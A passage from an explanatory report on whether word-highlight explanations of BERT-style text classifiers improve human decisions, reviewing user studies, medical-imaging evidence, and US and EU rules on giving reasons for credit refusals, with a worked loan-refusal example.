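Here *g* is 7/80, or 8.75 points, and *l* is 4/20, or 20 points. The change is positive only if the classifier is right at least 70% of the time. If its accuracy fell to 60% on a new kind of headline and people kept behaving the same way, the explanation would lower their accuracy by 2.75 points.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Some experiments test how well people understand the model instead of how well they make decisions. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output for new inputs, including outputs that are wrong. This would help an auditor, who needs to know how a classifier will behave on texts she hasn't seen.

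Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of a film-review classifier and an income classifier, before and after seeing explanations. Half of the outputs were wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true label. For film reviews, they predicted about 63% of outputs correctly before seeing explanations. The five explanation methods changed that accuracy by −1.9 to +3.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. LIME improved predictions by 11 points for the income classifier, which used a table of personal data, but by only 1 point for the film-review classifier, which used text.

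LIME's word weights can fail to help a person predict when a classifier will change its label. One classifier rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when the researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given all three original words tiny weights, so a student who trusted the weights would have expected no change. Students gave 13 answers after seeing explanations of various kinds, and only 7 were correct.

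That text classifier was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network without BERT's pretraining. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a fine-tuned BERT that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 89.8% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. The study had 173 crowd workers, about 25 for each combination of model and explanation. They guessed the model's label for each review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. They practised on 20 reviews, watching the output change as they typed, then took a test without explanations on 10 others.

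| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses of BERT's label | BERT's label changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. For the last two rows, Arora and colleagues trained a simple model, with one fixed weight per word, to imitate BERT. Seeing its weights together with a list of its strongest words for each label significantly improved people's ability to change BERT's label. The weights alone may have helped, but that result could be due to chance. People can apply a list of cue words to the next review because it describes how the classifier behaves in general, whereas the words highlighted in one review may not appear in another.

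Integrated gradients did help during practice, when the highlights were visible. People changed 23.6% of labels, compared with 15.0% without an explanation. Practice is closer to the case of a loan applicant who receives an explanation of her own refusal and wants to know what to change. But the edited text had to describe the same hotel stay, so success meant fooling the classifier, whereas the applicant needs to know which honest changes would work.

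Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found that explanations can even make people worse at predicting a classifier. They tested three programs that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, two of them based on RoBERTa. The 36 participants, all students with a background in computer science, predicted the detectors' outputs before and after studying explanations from one method. Anchor, one of the three methods, gives a rule, such as a set of words that will usually produce the same label. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far the explanations helped them understand why the detector reached its decision:

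| Method | Correct before | Correct after | *p*-value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 |

The method that people rated highest lowered their accuracy by almost 10 points. SHAP did best in most of the researchers' tests of faithfulness and stability, but the 2.3-point gain in accuracy it produced could easily be due to chance. Good results on the tests described in earlier sections therefore don't guarantee that an explanation will help anyone learn how a classifier behaves.

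The comparison between methods is less certain. The 36 people were divided among three methods, so each group was small, and no group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations. The displays also differed, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word. LIME may have done badly because ten words gave people a simple but misleading rule.

Simulation tests are also limited as evidence about decisions. They usually hide the explanation of the text in question because it could give away the answer, but investors and clinicians see the explanation and the prediction together. They may notice a problem with that prediction even if they can't predict the model's next output.

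### Accuracy of people and classifiers together

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured people's decisions directly in an experiment with 1,626 crowd workers. They noticed that explanations had seemed helpful in earlier studies mainly because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with AI and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting its every prediction. They therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

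Around 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The classifier was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and LIME supplied the highlights:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 84% |
| People alone | 82% |
| People who saw the prediction and the classifier's confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw highlighted words | 88% |

People and the classifier did better together than either did alone, but the highlights added no measurable benefit. Roughly estimated from the averages and their spread, the highlights' effect was between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 0.5, so a large benefit is unlikely for this task. Bansal and colleagues also found no significant benefit for book reviews or for law-school admission questions, where experts wrote the explanations in sentences.

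The overall difference for beer reviews was small because two larger effects partly cancelled out. Highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They mostly increased agreement with the classifier, like the explanation in the invented headline example. The researchers saw the same pattern for admission questions, but for book reviews the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Most of its mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy. People may use highlights to understand a mistake they can clearly see, but take them as reasons to agree when they are unsure. Each set of 50 reviews included only eight wrong predictions, so the results for wrong predictions depend heavily on which reviews the researchers selected.

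One of the researchers picked out short, convincing phrases by hand, but people who saw them were no more accurate than people who saw LIME's highlights. They were more satisfied, however. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence.

The confidence score is a demanding and practical baseline. RoBERTa's original probabilities did not reliably reflect how often it was right, so Bansal and colleagues adjusted them on separate examples before showing them to participants. A firm that displays "positive, 94%" without this adjustment may mislead its staff, with or without highlights. The participants also learned immediately whether each answer was correct, and some said this changed how much they relied on the AI. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant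 repays, so she has far fewer chances to learn when the classifier is wrong.

### Clinicians and medical images

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. The median study had 10 participants, and the reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

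Of 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, the review classifies 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. These figures make explanations look more useful than they are, because the improvement in some of the positive studies was over having no AI, rather than over having AI without explanations.

Ud Din and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with SmoothGrad highlights added as an explanation. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and the explanation. The review counts this as a positive result, but the explanations added only 0.8 points of the six-point improvement, and that gain was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, 0.8 points is about seven more correct readings out of 875. Some of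 that gain may have come from looking at the scans again, because the conditions came in a fixed order. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed after seeing an explanation, 31% were incorrect.

Results for highlights were no better in other studies that controlled for the prediction or took place in real clinical use. In a trial with 16 orthopaedists, adding coloured maps to the AI's predictions did not improve diagnosis. In a breast-cancer study of 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest display. When a hospital used AI with highlighted chest X-rays in its emergency department, the 45 physicians didn't change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. However, another study of clinical use, at three centres, reported significantly better diagnosis, so the setting and the kind of explanation may matter.

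Only six studies tested whether explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of the AI's mistakes. Two found that they reduced it, two found that they increased it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues exclude the largest experiment they discuss from their main count because people drew its explanations by hand. In that experiment, which covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, highlighting parts of the image did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

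### What carries over to text

The review excludes clinical text, so its figures are not estimates of how a discharge-note classifier would affect clinicians. A study of such a classifier would still need a prediction-only group, because that need doesn't depend on the kind of data. Over-reliance is also worth taking seriously for text, since Bansal and colleagues found it with RoBERTa and highlighted words.

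The effect could be larger or smaller for long documents. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch and the rest of the scan within seconds. In a ten-page medical record, highlights might save a clinician time by leading her to a passage she would otherwise have missed, but they might also encourage her to skip the unshaded pages. Among participants in Bansal and colleagues' study who mentioned using the highlights, 27% of those reading beer reviews and 32% of those reading book reviews said they read faster as a result. Readers lose little by skimming a short review, but an experiment with medical records would have to measure both the time saved and the important facts missed.

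The user's expertise also matters. A crowd worker can judge a beer review as well as anyone, but a clinician may know things about a patient that are not in the clinical note. That knowledge could help her reject a wrong prediction if the explanation leads her to use it.

### Preference and performance

Clinicians often say that they want explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw three types of explanation for predictions that a patient would deteriorate. The attributions scored each measurement, such as a heart rate at a certain hour. The counterfactuals showed changes to the patient's data that would lower the predicted risk, and the rules listed conditions that were enough to keep it high. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation, from −2 to +2:

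| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attributions scored highest on all three, by small but statistically significant margins. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences were no longer significant. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types together, and 30 preferred a short list of the most important measurements to a complete one. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' opinions didn't change.

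Brown and colleagues recommend making attributions the main type of explanation in clinical systems. Their results support this as a way to satisfy clinicians, but not as a way to improve decisions, because the researchers did not measure whether participants' judgments became more accurate. The model rated all five patients in the study as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk. No participant had to recognise a false alarm, so the study could not show whether explanations also increase trust in wrong predictions.

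The study did measure one change in behaviour. Clinicians listed the five measurements they thought mattered most and could revise the list after each explanation. Attributions led to the most revisions, an average of 0.81 changes per explanation. But an attribution display already ranks measurements by importance, so clinicians could use it to revise their lists more easily than they could use a counterfactual or a rule. The number of changes also doesn't show whether the new lists were better.

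People's ratings of explanations have been a poor guide to how well they perform with them, in studies that measured both. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the classifier's outputs better when they rated an explanation higher. In the study of machine-text detectors, participants rated LIME highest even though it lowered their accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI system's output.

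The review favours other types of explanation, such as similar past cases and counterfactuals. But the best-designed study it cites in support of them compared understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 people who weren't medical experts. There is less evidence about decisions. In a study of 16 clinicians, similar cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. This is promising, but not enough to show that the advantage would hold for a text classifier.

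### Showing people conflicting explanations

If a single explanation mainly persuades people to agree, showing them a case for the opposite answer might make them more careful. Bansal and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words in a review that supported each of the two labels, either always or only when the classifier was unsure. People then agreed with the classifier less often on reviews where it was unsure, which were also the ones it was more likely to get wrong. But doubting the classifier helps only if people can then find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

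In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) showed people an opposing explanation from a second model. The two models had similar accuracy but disagreed about whether the same hotel review was fake or genuine. In their experiment, people who saw the conflicting explanations relied less on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy didn't fall.

This is some of the most direct evidence that disagreement between models can be useful to a person. But less over-reliance with the same accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. In the invented headline example, suppose a conflicting explanation led the person to accept 10 wrong predictions instead of 13, but also to reject three more correct ones. Her accuracy would still be 82%, and the change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong prediction is worse than rejecting a correct one. To show that reliance became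 more appropriate, a study would have to find that people accepted fewer wrong predictions without an equal rise in the number of correct ones they rejected.

Fake reviews also leave little room for improvement, because people are bad at recognising them. Doubting a prediction might do more good in a hospital, where a clinician can examine the patient or order a test. In one small study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely than with an ordinary single prediction.

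Conflicting labels have a statistical advantage that conflicting highlights lack. When two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If both are equally accurate overall, each must be right on exactly half of the cases where they disagree. Suppose each is 85% accurate and they disagree on 12% of cases. The deployed classifier is then right 50% of the time when they disagree and about 90% of the time when they agree:

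(0.85 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 0.90

A warning that the models disagree therefore directs a person's attention to the predictions that most need checking.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the loan applicant whom two models refuse for different reasons, because both models predict the same label. A loan officer who saw both explanations might doubt a correct decision, or might find two reasons more convincing than one even when the decision was wrong. A lender could test this on past applications with known outcomes by showing some officers one explanation and others both, then comparing how often each group accepted correct and incorrect predictions.

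## What evidence would a credit or investment decision require?

A lender who cites highlighted words in a refusal letter needs stronger evidence that they explain the model's output than an analyst who sees them on a screen. The analyst who sees "positive, 94%" beside the Varno headline can read the article before she buys any shares, but a loan applicant can't check the label "refuse" in the same way. Lenders in the United States and the European Union also have legal duties to explain such decisions to the applicant.

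### Advice to analysts and decisions about applicants

Financial firms handle many kinds of text that suit an encoder, including news, borrowers' descriptions of their plans, customer complaints, and staff messages that compliance departments screen for misconduct. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023) lists fraud detection, market surveillance, trading and credit underwriting among the current uses of deep neural networks in finance.

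A news classifier usually gives advice. If its label is wrong, the firm or its clients lose money, but nobody has a right to know why the firm didn't buy Varno shares. The firm mainly needs evidence, from headlines the model has never seen, that the labels predict something worth trading on after trading costs. Explanations can't supply that evidence. Highlights might still help analysts notice wrong labels, and the firm can test this by comparing staff who see highlights with staff who see only the predictions. It should first run a removal test on its own model, because in the 2021 headline experiments many words had to be removed before BERT changed its label.

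When a trading program acts directly on the label, nobody reads the highlights before the trade. They matter only if the firm later wants to know why it bought the shares.

Compliance screening also allows a person to check the text. A highlight that takes an officer to the right sentence of a long message saves her time even if it only partly explains the model's output, because she judges the sentence herself. But highlights appear only on messages the classifier flags, so the firm has to read a random sample of the rest to find out what the classifier misses.

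In lending, the missing cases are harder to recover, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same gap in hiring, where employers mostly observe the performance of people they hired. High accuracy on past loans is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate for the kinds of applicants the lender used to refuse.

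### Good predictions with untested explanations

Studies of financial models often have much better evidence for the predictions than for the explanations. *Explainable Self-Attention Modeling for Financial Vulnerability Prediction* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.4 million weekly records from customers of the British bank NatWest. Its model has attention layers like BERT's but reads 24 numbers about a person's finances instead of text. It predicts whether the person received social benefits that week, which the researchers use as a sign of financial vulnerability.

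In Xu and colleagues' study, the model gave a recipient a higher score than a non-recipient about 90% of the time. Layer-wise relevance propagation attributed its high-risk predictions mostly to variable income, irregular payments, unemployment and the source of income. They report no removal test, random comparison or retrained model, so the study supports the model's ranking of people but doesn't check the reasons given for that ranking. They also conclude that the model's errors come from systematic limits in how it combines evidence, not from random variation. The obvious test would be to retrain the model with other seeds.

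Using this model would also create a legal problem for an American lender. It is trained to identify people who receive public assistance, and US law prohibits discrimination against applicants because their income comes from that source. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could make a refusal based on such a score look harmless if it highlighted "irregular payments".

### The Bank of England experiment

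Kumar and colleagues tested whether explanations remain stable when a model's settings change slightly. Their paper is research by Bank of England staff and academics and does not state the Bank's policy. They trained many neural networks on the same data, varying the random seed, the number of training passes, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of units and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). They generated the explanations with a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network.

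One dataset contained 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. The other contained daily returns for 75 large British companies from 2001 to 2019. The researchers tested two kinds of sequence network, LSTM and GRU, on the share returns from before and during the financial crisis.

For each pair of models, they measured the average distance *d* between the explanations and, separately, between the predictions. They then converted each distance into a similarity from 0 to 100:

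similarity = 100 × (largest *d* − *d*) / (largest *d* − smallest *d*)

A regression then estimated a starting level of similarity and the effect of each difference in settings:

| Model and test | Explanations, starting level | Predictions, starting level | Explanations, effect of seed | Predictions, effect of seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card default | 52.8 | 73.9 | −3.9 | −8.3 |
| Shares, LSTM, before crisis | 59.6 | 86.1 | −6.4 | −3.9 |
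| Shares, LSTM, during crisis | 52.9 | 88.9 | −6.4 | −2.5 |
| Shares, GRU, before crisis | 52.0 | 85.0 | −8.0 | −1.2 |
| Shares, GRU, during crisis | 55.3 | 88.8 | −7.4 | −1.1 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models predict similarly but explain differently. The seed results show that an arbitrary choice changes the explanations, since all five effects are statistically significant. The comparison with predictions is much weaker because the similarity formula rescales each set of distances to its own range, so one unusual model can make all the other models' predictions look alike. Suppose three pairs of models have prediction distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and explanation distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The second pair's distance is 0.02 for both, but its similarity is 89 for predictions and 50 for explanations.

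Accuracy also gives little evidence that the card networks had learned anything. They were right about 78% to 80% of the time, while always predicting repayment would have been right for 77.9% of the customers. The networks may still have ranked customers usefully. But Kumar and colleagues required only 78% accuracy of "high-performing" models. That threshold barely excludes a model that has learned nothing, and explanations of such models would vary for that reason alone.

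In the card data, repayment status in the latest month was the most important feature in 34% of the models and the least important in another 34%, while sex was the most important in 9%. This may be because the researchers averaged scores without removing their signs. Positive scores for late payers would then largely cancel negative scores for prompt ones, so a small change could move a strong feature from the top of the list to the bottom.

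Logistic regression gave stable explanations and was about as accurate as the networks, and Kumar and colleagues recommend that firms consider simpler models for high-stakes decisions. They compare SHAP values for the networks with coefficients for the regression, which are different quantities, but their advice doesn't depend on that comparison. If a simple model is just as accurate, a lender has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of a network's explanations. The choice is harder for text, because a simple model may be less accurate, as it was for the French news articles.

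### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. These must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The duty also covers unfavourable changes to an existing account, such as closing a credit line.

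This wording closely matches the claim that certain words drove the model's output, so the lender needs evidence about the model that made the decision, not about a retrained copy. Regulation B does not require the reason to be sensible. Under its official commentary, lenders must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, and they need not explain the connection.

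The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) takes the position that a lender that bases credit decisions on complex algorithms owes reasons even if it doesn't understand its own technology. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers the checklist of common reasons that the CFPB gives lenders. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Nor would "purchasing history" if the model had reacted to a particular type of shop.

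Industry lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty instead of resolving it. The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars, effective May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

The withdrawal did not remove the accuracy requirement, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements and imposed no duties of their own. According to the commentary on the sample form, which predates the circulars, ticking the closest item on the list is not enough if it isn't the factor the lender used. Lenders and applicants did lose the agency's view of how specific a reason drawn from unusual data should be.

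The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments remove the "effects test", narrow the rule against discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons. The effects test allowed claims against a lender whose neutral-looking practice harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Without it, evidence that an encoder penalises a phrase common in one ethnic group has less force under Regulation B, although the ban on treating people differently because of their ethnicity remains.

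### Principal reasons and counterfactuals

A principal reason is a factor that counted against an applicant, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" with "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". American lenders generally give no more than four principal reasons, and they may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short.

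Regulation B's commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented scorecard, more points are better:

| Factor | This applicant | Just above the pass mark | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness of income | 10 | 22 | 18 |
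| Age of business | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 21 | 19 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in steadiness of income (12 points) when she is compared with people just above the pass mark, and in the age of her business (11 points) when she is compared with all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, and a letter that lists both factors would avoid the need to choose between them. Neither method finds the smallest change that would get her approved.

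This calculation is awkward with an encoder because the inputs are words. Most applications don't contain the word "seasonal", so there is no average score among approved applicants to compare with hers. The lender would first have to group words into factors, such as steadiness of income, and that grouping is an interpretation that needs its own evidence. Adding up single-word occlusion scores within a group is also unsafe, because occlusion undercounts words that overlap.

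### Guidance for banks' model validators

A bank's validators check a model independently of the people who built it. American banks followed the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 letter from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Two other banking agencies issued the same text. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models the same day, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

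SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In it, the agencies ask for three kinds of evidence. Validators judge whether the model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it as customers and conditions change. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models as practical ways to judge the design. They let the bank decide which measures to use and how well those must perform.

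The guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones (systems that produce content or act with some independence), so it applies to a fine-tuned BERT that sorts loan applications but not to a chatbot prompted to give the same label. If a bank switched to a decoder for steadier explanations, as Zhang and colleagues at Workday recommend for audit work, the guidance would no longer cover its model. The agencies would still expect the bank to set suitable controls, and the OCC has said that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

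The agencies state that SR 26-2 is not enforceable, so they can't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. An inaccurate refusal letter would be such a breach, so the duty to give accurate reasons is a firmer basis for testing explanations than the guidance.

Supervisors have been slower to ask whether explanations are stable. Kumar and colleagues observed in 2023 that papers by the European Banking Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England had called for explainability without discussing how fragile explanations can be. They suggest that regulators ask banks whether they test for this fragility and whether they tried a simpler model first.

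### European rules on automated credit decisions

European data-protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court states that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it.

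The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. It must give any of the information it considers a trade secret to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains.

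Highlighted words could partly meet this duty by pointing to the personal data that affected the result, but they don't describe the procedure. A customer who sees "seasonal" in red can't tell whether the company used only her text, combined it with her payment history, or applied a fixed cut-off. She also needs to know which of her data the company used but did not highlight, because the mistake she wants to challenge may be in that data.

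The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect fraud. According to Mukundan and colleagues' summary of the relevant articles, providers must examine what their data are assumed to measure, give the firms that use the system enough information, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. An attribution covers only the model's output, so it can't show whether a loan officer followed the label automatically or had his own reasons.

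Lenders have more time to comply than the Act originally gave them. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that high-risk duties would apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The data-protection duty in C-203/22 applies in the meantime.

### Working through one refusal

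Suppose a sole trader applies for a loan with this text:

> I sell garden furniture. Sales are seasonal and the business was recently founded. My savings would cover six months' rent.

The lender's encoder gives "refuse" a probability of 0.62, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. The display highlights "seasonal". Before writing to her, the lender runs the model on some altered versions, with these invented results:

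| Version of the application | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.62 |
| "seasonal" masked | 0.47 |
| "seasonal" changed to "higher in summer" | 0.48 |
| "seasonal" changed to "steady all year" | 0.40 |
| "recently founded" masked | 0.57 |
| "was recently founded" changed to "is ten years old" | 0.45 |
| Steady sales, with "I borrowed to add a winter range" | 0.54 |

Masking confirms that "seasonal" affected the output more than "recently founded" did. A letter that gave "seasonal income" as the reason would still be misleading, because the model would have approved the third row, which describes the same pattern of sales in other words. The model reacted to the word, so another furniture seller with identical income could get a loan by describing it differently. Rewording the letter wouldn't fix this, so the lender should send the application to a loan officer and report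 the fault to whoever maintains the model.

If the reworded version had scored 0.61, the lender would have reasonable evidence that the model was responding to seasonal income itself, however it was described. Similar scores on more paraphrases would strengthen that evidence. "Seasonal income" would then be a defensible principal reason, and the applicant could check whether their income was in fact seasonal.

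She would still not know what to do. Claiming that sales are steady brings the probability down to 0.40, but she can't honestly write that until her business changes. If she borrows to sell winter goods, the new debt pushes the probability back up to 0.54. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone changes jobs to earn more but loses the benefit of long employment, which the model also counted. They point out that such explanations assume one feature can change while everything else stays the same.

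Waiting might be easier for the applicant. The lender could try "two years old", "three years old" and so on until the label changes, then tell her roughly when to apply again. If the lender retrains its model every year, it should test these versions on several retrained copies and not promise her any result that depends on a single copy.

The most useful change to an application may be to add evidence that no method can highlight because the text doesn't mention it, such as a signed contract with a hotel or two years of tax returns. A loan officer who knows what usually persuades the lender could suggest documents, and the lender could then add a truthful description of them to the text and rerun the model.

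The lender's validator has to judge the letters as a whole. She would repeat these substitutions on a large sample of past refusals and record how often changing the stated factor changes the output, and how often merely paraphrasing it does. She would also retrain the classifier and count how many refusals turn into approvals. If loan officers make the final decision, she also needs their recorded reasons, because a letter that reports only the model's highlights would be inaccurate if an officer refused the loan for another reason.

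Next she has to ask whether "seasonal" deserves its weight. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard formula for what happens when a model omits a relevant fact. If an outcome depends on *X*₁ and *X*₂ with true effects *β*₁ and *β*₂, a regression that leaves out *X*₂ gives *X*₁ the effect

*b*₁ = *β*₁ + *β*₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁)

Suppose seasonal sales raise the chance of default by 1 percentage point, low savings raise it by 10 points, and few applicants mention their savings. If 60% of seasonal businesses have low savings, compared with 20% of others, the last fraction in the formula is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A model without data on savings would assign seasonal sales an effect of 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5 points. This is correct as a forecast for seasonal businesses in general, and an attribution that reports it is faithful. But it is a poor reason to refuse the furniture seller, who has six months'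 rent saved. The validator can look for such cases by comparing repayment among seasonal businesses with and without savings, at least for the loans the lender approved.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution write down the exact claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the limits of its use, and what will happen if the evidence fails. For the lender, the claim might be that the factors in its letters are the ones that most affected the deployed model's output. If the validator found that paraphrases often reversed the label, the lender would have to stop using the classifier to refuse applicants and reconsider the refusals it had already made.

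A supervisor needs to be able to repeat the validator's work by picking a letter, loading the version of the model that made the decision, and getting the same result. She also needs a list of every model the lender trained, to guard against the lender choosing a model for its convenient explanations, which Kumar and colleagues call a moral hazard.

Her one concern that no single lender can investigate is whether many firms' models fail together. Kumar and colleagues linked pairs of stock-price models whose predictions were highly correlated, then calculated the proportion of other models to which each was linked. For the LSTM and GRU models together, this rose from 0.24 before the financial crisis to 0.59 during it. The size of the increase is uncertain. The method links pairs in the top quarter of correlations, so a cut-off set separately for each period should give about 0.25 both times,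 but rounding the correlations to one decimal place creates ties, which can cause many more pairs to be linked.

The concern is still reasonable for lenders that fine-tune the same downloaded encoder. If their models all inherit its response to "seasonal", every one of these lenders could refuse the furniture seller, each with a different explanation. A supervisor could detect this by sending the same invented applications to every lender's model and comparing the labels.

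## What evidence would a clinical decision require?

The evidence required for a clinical encoder depends on how people use its labels. A clinician can check a doubtful label against the patient in front of her, but many clinical encoders are used where no patient is present.

### How directly an error reaches a patient

The table starts with the uses furthest from a patient:

| Use | What a wrong label can do |
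|---|---|
| Screening medical literature | Hide a sound trial from clinicians, or recommend a weak one |
| Sorting reports for planning | Distort a hospital's figures on why patients have scans |
| Coding diagnoses | Put a wrong diagnosis in a bill, a registry or a patient's record |
| Assessing care needs | Leave someone with too little help at home, if staff follow the label |
| Flagging notes for treatment or follow-up | Send care to the wrong patient and miss the right one |

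The order can change with circumstances. A billing code becomes more dangerous if an emergency doctor later reads it as an established diagnosis, and a care-need label does less harm if the assessor sees it only after deciding.

For the first two uses, an explanation mainly has to help staff find faults in the classifier. For the last, a hospital also needs evidence that acting on the label helps patients, which an explanation can't provide. *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* (Sun, 2026) concerns a use close to the last one in the table. Sun turned patients' age, stress level, medication and other data into sentences, and an encoder for medical text used them to predict mental-health outcomes with 90.2% accuracy. SHAP and LIME then identified the attributes that contributed most to the predictions. These results come from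 one public dataset, so a clinic can't assume that the accuracy or the attributes would hold for its own patients.

### Five words from an MRI report

Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted to count the reasons people with multiple sclerosis have MRI scans at a Dutch hospital group (*Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*). A radiologist labelled 823 reports as diagnosis (271), progression (531) or monitoring for complications (21). The researchers fine-tuned three Dutch encoders and classified each report with a model trained on all the others. The best encoder, BERTje, was right 90% of the time, while always answering "progression" would be right 65% of the time. Logistic regression on weighted word counts reached 89%.

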